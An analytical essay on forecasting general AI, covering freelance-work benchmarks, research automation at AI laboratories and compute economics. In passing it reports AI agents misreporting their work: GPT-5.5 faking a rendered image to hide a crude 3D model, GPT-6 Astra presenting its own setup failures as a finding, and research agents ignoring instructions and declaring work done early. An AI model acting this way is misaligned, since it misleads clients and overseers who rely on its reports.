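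Larger samples also show a general factor, but researchers disagree about what it measures. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "achievement" instead of intelligence because the tests, like school exams, mostly measured what a model had already learned. Chollet's objection applies here too, since a developer can raise a model's scores by supplying enough training data.

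*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 openly available models. The structure that best predicted held-back answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each test. The relationship between a model's size and the general factor had a stability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the relationship between size and raw test scores. So the general factor doesn't just reflect the choice of tests.

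But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns accounted for size separately in his own statistical model, the factor was no longer necessary, and the model better predicted results on tests not used to fit it. Size is an input developers pay for, not an ability, and increasing it could raise one general ability or many separate ones.

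### One ability or many purchases

Epoch calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

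Both worlds produce the same scores. Write the score of model i on test j as

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ + eᵢⱼ

xᵢ is the model's underlying ability in the deep world, and the effort its developer put into each of the separate abilities in the contingent world. eᵢⱼ is everything specific to that model on that test. If these specific effects are independent and have the same variance on every test, the correlation between any two tests is V(x) / (V(x) + V(e)), where V is variance. With V(x) = 17 and V(e) = 8, the correlation is 17/25, or 0.68, and the first component of ten such tests explains 71% of the variance. These results are the same whichever meaning x has, so no analysis of the scores alone can reveal which world produced them.

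An experiment could show whether scores rise together because models get better at learning in general or because developers work on each subject separately. For example, two laboratories might each have released three models that scored 20, 40 and 60 on every one of three tests, in mathematics, law and staff rostering. The first laboratory achieved this by finding a better way of training models to learn. The second hired a team for each subject, then doubled and tripled the teams' budgets. If both stopped all work on rostering, the first laboratory's next model might still score 80 on that test, while the second's would stay at 60.

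If the link between general capability and success at paid work is deep, nobody could make a model much better at managing without making it better at everything, so a serious effort to automate management would also be an effort to build general AI. If the link is contingent, the same effort would improve the model's management but little else.

History has examples of both. AlphaGo could play only Go, but early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook many specialised language programs. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on agents that write code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

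Epoch also suggests finding an unusual task that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. New tests also get more attention if the best models fail them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample. Controlled training experiments avoid both problems, and so far they suggest a good deal of transfer to similar office tasks and much less to different kinds of decision.

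If abilities rise together mostly for contingent reasons, progress can still be broad and fast. Epoch sees no reason in principle why developers couldn't train models on almost everything, as long as they keep getting enough money, data and computing power. But they would have to pay for each improvement separately, so if investment fell, progress would slow in any ability that no one was still funding.

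### What clients would accept

Freelance work is a useful comparison because most academic tests are very different from it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test of 240 projects that professionals on the freelance platform Upwork had already completed. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

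An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the projects private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. Developers have since released stronger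 models, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now.

Success at paid work and general capability have clearly risen together over this period, but part of the rise in paid work came from giving agents more resources. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had up to $150, a choice of more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, so the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models themselves improved.

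Among models of similar age, the connection is looser. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with a table showing it ahead on 19 varied tests, but its automation rate was only 1.25%, or three of 240 projects. Manus, a product built for carrying out tasks, reached 2.5%, or six projects. A gap of three projects could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence against a general factor. Still, Gemini 3 Pro automated so few projects that its lead on the tests was of little use to a client at the time.

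The freelance results also conflict with a popular measure of general progress, the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a person would need. Longer programming tasks are usually harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones in the Remote Labor Index. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecaster therefore can't conclude from a model's success on two-day programming tasks that it can handle two-day jobs in general.

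Automatic grading would have made the models look much more successful. The Center adjusted an AI judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, but when tested on new ones, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, though its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, which AI agents are still bad at. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them, though a poor measure of how much of their work was acceptable.

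None of this measures management directly. Scale Labs left out projects that involve dealing with clients, physical labour or results that take a long time to appear. Ruth, the hotel manager, might commission the kind of project it kept, such as a new logo or a plan of the restaurant, but she would still have to decide whether the hotel needed it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* covers tests somewhat closer to her job. In July 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis published indices for six areas of work, including finance, law, healthcare, and strategy and operations. Fable 5 came first in all six, as the deep explanation would predict, but the ranking below the top few models varied considerably between areas. In strategy and operations, Fable 5 scored 12 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost over a hundred times as much per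 task. A firm could reasonably choose the less capable model, so the most capable model need not do the most paid work.

### Hard tests and low scores

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, chose the hardest and most valuable work it could find for its GDPx test. The test covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and AI research (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Kan, Megalaa and Patel left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where the most capable models are worth their price. The test's website lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist firms (SemiAnalysis, *GDPx*).

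In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The business website Under30CEO reports that models normally have eight hours for each task. When SemiAnalysis launched the test in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

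This record didn't last the month. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 had also reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and the older GPT-5.4 had scored 83% on GDPval. AI can seem able to do almost everything or almost nothing, depending on which of these scores is cited.

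Such large differences are compatible with a strong general factor, because a correlation doesn't depend on how hard the tests are. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and tests on a common scale, using a formula of this form:

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model scores 12% on a test 2 units above its capability and 88% on a test 2 units below it. A model 0.6 units more capable scores 20% and 93% on the same tests. The November jump on GDPx could therefore reflect a general improvement that would barely show on an easier test.

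The general factor is less good at explaining which model leads in each field. In early November, Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and trading, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research. The three companies train their models in broadly similar ways, yet the models have different strengths, which fits the contingent explanation better than the deep one. However, the 206 tasks cover eleven fields, or only about 19 tasks per field, so some of these leads may be due to chance.

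Safety filters explain part of the pattern. Kan and colleagues note that filters sometimes block the strongest models from working in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions), and they think weaker filters probably explain Gemini's win in biology. A filter lowers a model's economic capability without making it less intelligent. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly on Vending-Bench and earned less.

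### What a forecaster may infer

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that general AI, in the cognitive sense, will arrive within five years. She then learns of a result that she considers three times as likely if general AI arrives in that time than if it does not. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 4 by three gives 3 to 4, so her new probability is about 43%.

The ratio between the two probabilities determines how much a result should change her belief, however impressive the result is. If she would have given the result a 60% chance with general AI near and a 50% chance otherwise, the ratio is 1.2 and her belief rises only from 20% to 23%. A result she had already taken into account when she arrived at 20% should not change her belief at all.

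She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second result of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, if it were independent of the first. If it was certain to follow from the first, she should stay at 43%. When one new model improves on the Remote Labor Index, GDPx and Vending-Bench 2 together, the three results are largely one piece of evidence. A strong general factor therefore makes any single success at paid work more informative about general capability, but makes each further success by the same model less informative.

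The next table applies the arithmetic to four kinds of news. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| News | Probability if general AI is near | Probability if it is not | Ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel chain removes its managers by using self-service check-in and fixed refunds | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| A general model runs a small shop at a profit with friendly customers | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
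| A general model does well in several unfamiliar businesses without special training for them | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Two years later, few firms use AI managers | 80% | 90% | 0.9 | 18% |

The hotel chain's news is worthless as evidence that general AI is near, because owners can redesign a job to suit simple programs either way. The same is true of years of progress in scheduling software. A profitable shop is slightly better evidence, since the model had to deal with suppliers and customers in ordinary language, but friendly customers and a good checklist could explain much of its success.

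A model's success at running several unfamiliar businesses at once would be harder to explain without general ability. Even then, the forecaster would want to know how the developer trained it. In the contingent world, a laboratory could buy simulations of thirty industries and produce a model that seemed able to manage any business but failed in a thirty-first industry. The evidence for general ability is strongest when the work includes situations that nobody could have prepared the model for.

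One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an informal trial of this kind, in which Fable 5.2 had to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and waterworks local governments were about to pay for. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. This is impressive planning in a field where the model probably had no special training. But a business also needs paying customers, and the 15 online businesses that AI agents had devised for Andon Labs sold almost nothing.

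The last row of the table concerns slow adoption, which people often cite as evidence against rapid progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes that move at different speeds. Electric power took about forty years to noticeably raise factory productivity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only when they rearranged the whole factory around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly.

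If they are right, a forecaster will learn little about what models can do from the number of firms using them. A hospital might take years to let an AI manager allocate its beds, even if the AI was better at it than people from the start, because the hospital would need to settle who was liable, connect old computer systems and persuade the nurses. This is why the ratio in the last row is close to 1. It would be much further below 1 if many firms had tried AI managers and had every incentive to keep them, but went back to people because the work was poor.

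The argument also counts against expecting general AI to show up quickly in employment figures. People don't necessarily lose one project for every project that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is what one would expect if clients used AI to attempt more ambitious projects.

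Forecasts often mix the two kinds of capability. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047. Both groups answered before Fable 5's result on the Remote Labor Index.

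These dates are not forecasts of general AI in the cognitive sense, because the word "every" makes the milestone depend on the last occupation AI masters. If there were 100 such occupations, and AI had a 99% chance of mastering each by some date, the chance that it had mastered them all would be only 37% if the occupations were independent, but close to 99% if they all depended on a single ability. So a forecaster who believes in the deep world should expect a much shorter wait between the first occupations and the last than one who believes in the contingent world.

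A less demanding definition of AGI gives a far earlier date. One Useful Thing defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. This definition doesn't cover most jobs, including management, because computer work is only part of them. A forecaster could accept both the judgement about Fable 5.2 and the panel's date of 2050, since a model can be close to expert at most computer tasks and still be decades away from beating the best professionals in the last occupation on the list.

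## Would automating research management speed up AI development?

An automated manager could speed up the development of general AI without being general itself, if it helped AI laboratories do research faster. The size of the speedup would depend on how much of AI research is planning and management, and on whether AI can do that work.

### The work of an AI laboratory

To predict when AI will automate AI research, forecasters have mostly extended trends that are easy to measure, such as growth in computing power. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) argues that these trends leave out much of the job. An AI system may be able to retrain a small language model but not coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Epoch therefore listed more than sixty tasks that people do at frontier laboratories and sorted them into six categories. The paper's title refers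 to O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.

| Category | What it covers | Planning and management within it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Almost all of it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning experiments |
| Build | Code and datasets | Little |
| Run | Training and testing models, keeping hardware busy, serving models to users | Supervising runs, scheduling machines |
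| Analyse | Experiments, models, other people's work | Little |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Status reports and feedback |

Suppose a team wants to make its next model better at long tasks. It has to decide between a new kind of training data and a new method of reinforcement learning, and later decide whether to spend a hundred times as much on whichever does better in a small trial. It also has to design a trial that can show which works better. While the trial runs, someone has to notice if the model stops improving, even at three in the morning, and restart training from a saved copy.

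Researchers call the judgement behind such choices "taste". Epoch divided the tasks that need taste more finely than the others, because people disagree about them. It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Epoch admits that these ratings are quite subjective. It also admits that AI might one day make progress in a way that doesn't resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss.

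### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI applied Epoch's categories to its own agents in the first of two accounts it published in 2026. According to its September account, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total working time had been less than the people's. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text they produced.

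The length of a text is a poor guide to its importance, since the decision to abandon a project may take one line while the project's code takes thousands. But OpenAI also said directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

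The November account, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished a task on their own. Their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. For broader kinds of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

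The agents did best at monitoring runs, which resembles management because it is a form of supervision. People can specify this work in advance, like checking invoices in Ruth's hotel, because a run produces graphs and error messages, and the person watching it usually knows what trouble looks like. Deciding whether the run was worth starting is harder to specify, like deciding whether to close the restaurant.

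Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said that models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages of training) and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

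These are recollections, and people may give themselves too much credit. The success rates have a different weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones. If routine tasks make up 26% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to delegate mostly routine tasks, and that share rises to 72%, the overall rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. This example is extreme, and the models did improve in those months, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise came from better delegation.

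Running time is also an imperfect measure of research output. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, but it also had far more computing power. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November account, the agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. But OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured from late 2024. Delay probably explains part of the gap between the growth in running time and the growth in capabilities, because work that agents did in October will mostly show up in later models.

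### Choosing what to research

Planning studies is regular work at Epoch, which studies AI but doesn't build frontier models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from five areas of Epoch's work, including research planning and graphic design, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements across the five areas. Every output would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

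The models suggested promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who relied on this result might have cancelled a good project or started a pointless one.

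The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, and a person still has to find the mistakes, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work is automated. Epoch has partly automated one task, chart-making, and dropped it from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November repeat of the test with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none of which met the employee standard.

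In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a Princeton-led group (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set agents a longer task. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credit for computing, and access to the web. The original authors then marked the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent follows a study it can't see. The agent can't look up the answer, and the markers have already spent months on the question.

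The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their first ideas were good and closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When they reviewed their own drafts, they never recommended acceptance. They found many of the faults the human markers later found, but responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

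The two agents also managed their resources badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, and that one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. Both ignored instructions on exploration time and paper length.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of the debate about explosive AI progress, and say that they looked for collaborators who did not all share their views. To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the group repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly every failure recurred. All these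 models are now out of date, but the newer GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of mistake when it treated a badly chosen setting as a discovery.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from removing a human approval step, also limits the gain from automating research. Let d be the share of research effort that goes into deciding, m the factor by which AI speeds up deciding, and n the factor by which it speeds up everything else. Then

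overall speed-up = 1 / (d/m + (1 − d)/n)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent deciding what to do. If agents do the other 80 days of work 10 times faster, that work takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, making it 3.6 times faster. Deciding then takes up 71% of the project. Doing the other work 100 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.8, and it could never exceed 5 while deciding still took 20 days. If the other work is 10 times faster and AI also makes deciding 3 times faster, deciding takes 6.7 days, the project takes 14.7, and the overall speed-up is 6.8.

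| Share of effort spent deciding | Only deciding 3 times faster | Only the rest 10 times faster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 2.2 | 5.2 |

Automating the decisions first, while people still write the code and run the experiments, would make the 100-day project only 15% faster. Automating them after agents have taken over the rest of the work would nearly double its speed. Automating research management would therefore do little to speed up AI development until the other work is no longer slow.

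The 20% is an assumption. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, AI researchers described forming hypotheses as quick and carrying them out as slow, though they considered both crucial. That suggests deciding what to do takes a small share of the effort. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also assumes that much of the research at frontier laboratories amounts to software engineering, such as making complex systems more efficient. For work like that, deciding might take 5% of the effort or less, and a laboratory could go almost seven times faster without automating that part.

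But the formula counts only time, and the main value of a good decision is the work it saves. Suppose better choices let the team skip half of the 80 days' work by avoiding experiments that led nowhere. The project would take 60 days, even if deciding took as long as before. Making the same decisions instantly would only shorten the project to 80 days. An automated research manager that decided in seconds but doubled the number of useless experiments would slow the project down.

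### Two years' progress in one

Anthropic may already have had a speed-up like the one in the middle column of the table, though smaller. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models' abilities and risks, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its conclusions in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which covers only well-defined tasks, is a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

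METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without the AI.

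Anthropic got this speed-up while its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant and people made the important decisions. Staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate for everything AI touched, the formula would give a doubling overall only if AI had left about 45% of the process as slow as before, including decisions and waiting for training runs to finish. It is at least as likely that the staff overestimated their productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

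The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) Outsiders can't check much of the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much.

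The contrast with OpenAI's 17% is hard to interpret. METR compared Anthropic with its own past and included models the company had not released, while the OpenAI figure compares one company's index with Epoch's index for the whole field.

### If computing power is the limit

A laboratory with enough computing power for 100 experiments a month can't run 200, no matter how quickly its agents write the code. OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

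An episode in August 2026 suggests that computing power is already scarce at OpenAI. For security reasons, the company restricted experiments on its Astra models to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so researchers evidently already had other uses for it.

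If computing power limits research, automating coding mostly adds to the experiments waiting to run, and good judgement about which to run becomes more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and five lead to an improvement. A system that chose experiments well enough to raise that to ten would double the laboratory's progress without more chips. A shortage of computing power therefore limits the gains from automated coding more than those from automated research management, provided that the automated manager chooses better than people do.

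Some forecasting models are built around this distinction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, separates a "superhuman coder" from a "superhuman AI researcher", which also has the judgement of the best human researchers. The forecasters estimated that the first would make progress in AI methods about 5 times faster and the second about 25 times. Their later model multiplies two quantities, roughly

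research progress = experiments completed × average value of an experiment

Coding and computing power together determine how many experiments researchers can run, and adding coders without adding computing power helps less and less. Research taste determines how much researchers learn from each experiment. Doubling taste doubles the total they learn regardless of the supply of chips, at least until good ideas start to run out.

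The multipliers are the forecasters' judgements, and they can't yet be checked because nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher. The evidence from OpenAI and Epoch supports keeping the two inputs separate, because agents have become good at coding while their research judgement remains poor. A single figure for "research ability" would poorly describe an agent that sets up hundreds of experiments unaided but abandons its best idea on the first day.

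METR saw no significant bottleneck, in computing power or anything else, that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the study. Laboratories with enough revenue can also buy more computing power.

However, faster research does not necessarily lead to self-sustaining progress. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if each improvement in AI led, through faster research, to a further improvement a fifth as large, an initial gain of 10 points would bring another 2, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. The process would continue without outside help only if each gain produced another at least as large, which here would require a loop five times stronger.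 Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed. His estimate is compatible with METR's, since a laboratory can double its speed without setting off an intelligence explosion.

### Shopkeepers and research directors

A company might hope that training an AI to manage businesses would also teach it to manage research. The shadow evaluations give some idea of what would carry over. Spending less than half of a budget, stopping early and forgetting the instructions are mistakes any manager might make. The AI shopkeepers similarly lost track of their own policies. Training could probably help with these mistakes, since Shen and colleagues' model learned to make a budget last.

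The other failures were about research. Recognizing that a dataset was too small to refute an idea, or that a finding was too slight to publish, takes detailed knowledge of the field and of what has already failed in it. An agent doesn't gain that knowledge by running a vending machine for a year. Shen and colleagues' model also improved much less on problems that called for a different kind of decision, and going from stock control to choosing between theories is a bigger change than any they tested.

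Research also gives slower and less complete feedback than running a shop. A shop can tell from its sales within days whether a price was too high. A research decision may take months to show results, and a team that turned down an idea usually never learns whether it would have worked. Laboratories are still better placed than shops to train this kind of judgement, because they have records of thousands of their own experiments, including unpublished failures. If an AI does acquire research taste, it is more likely to learn it from those records than from management software.

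### How much management agents need

Much of a human manager's work, such as hiring, settling disputes and telling each worker what the others are doing, exists because the workers are people. An AI agent has no career to worry about, and a laboratory can quickly copy it along with everything it has read. Epoch makes a similar point about its own list, suggesting that AI might not need to write memos summarising key findings if it has other ways to share them. If most management work becomes unnecessary once agents replace people, automating it would do little to speed up research.

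So far, agents have created supervisory work. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Each researcher's agents run for a combined 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours, per day. If they returned a result every four hours of running time, the researcher would have about 11 results to check every day, which would take nearly six hours at half an hour each. Without checks, mistakes multiply, as they did when Kim and colleagues had agents work separately.

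A second agent that checked the work would relieve this bottleneck only if it caught the mistakes, which Seymour Cash mostly failed to do. The agents in the shadow evaluations found their own mistakes but failed to act on them, so a checker would have told them little they didn't already know, and they needed instead to be better at deciding what to do next.

The ability to choose which hypotheses to pursue would have to come mostly from the model. Software can show an agent its remaining budget or make it wait for approval, but it can't determine which of two hypotheses the agent should spend the next week on. Once a general model can make that choice well, it will also need less supervision, so a laboratory will have less use for a separate system to manage it.

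## Do the income and data from economic automation drive general AI forward?

Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and a laboratory with more revenue can buy more computing power. An automated manager that sold well could therefore bring general AI closer even if it supplied no new methods, models learned nothing from it and it never helped with research. How much closer depends on how much of the revenue goes into developing the next model.

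### From a sale to a training run

When a firm pays for an AI product, the laboratory that developed it spends part of the money on computing power. Researchers use some of that power for experiments and training, which make the next model more capable. Outsiders used to guess at most of these amounts, but in October 2026 Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

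Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how the company divided its spending on computing:

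| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| – for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| – for free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| – for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

For every dollar it earned in 2026, Anthropic spent at least 36 cents on computing for training, research and internal use. Some of this has little to do with general AI, since internal use includes staff using Claude for ordinary office work. Most of a laboratory's research computing also goes to work other than training the models it releases. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of the research and development computing budget at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and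 Z.ai.

Businesses now provide most of the revenue at both leading laboratories. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, put their share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June. Consumers provided 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of the year, but The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that business revenue has since overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than the company forecast. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion and Anthropic's about $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). None of these figures separates planning and management from other uses. Because so much of this revenue comes from writing software, the share from management products may be small.

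### A delay of four weeks

Suppose a laboratory's management assistant pays for 10% of its computing power, and that power grows fourfold a year. Without the assistant, the laboratory always has 90% of what it would have had, so it reaches any given amount of computing power a little later:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

Here s is the share of computing power lost, g is the factor by which computing power grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. With s = 0.1 and g = 4, the delay is 0.105 / 1.386 = 0.076 years, or about four weeks.

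| Share of computing power lost | Doubling each year | Tripling each year | Quadrupling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 22 weeks | 14 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 50% | 52 weeks | 33 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 80% | 121 weeks | 76 weeks | 61 weeks |

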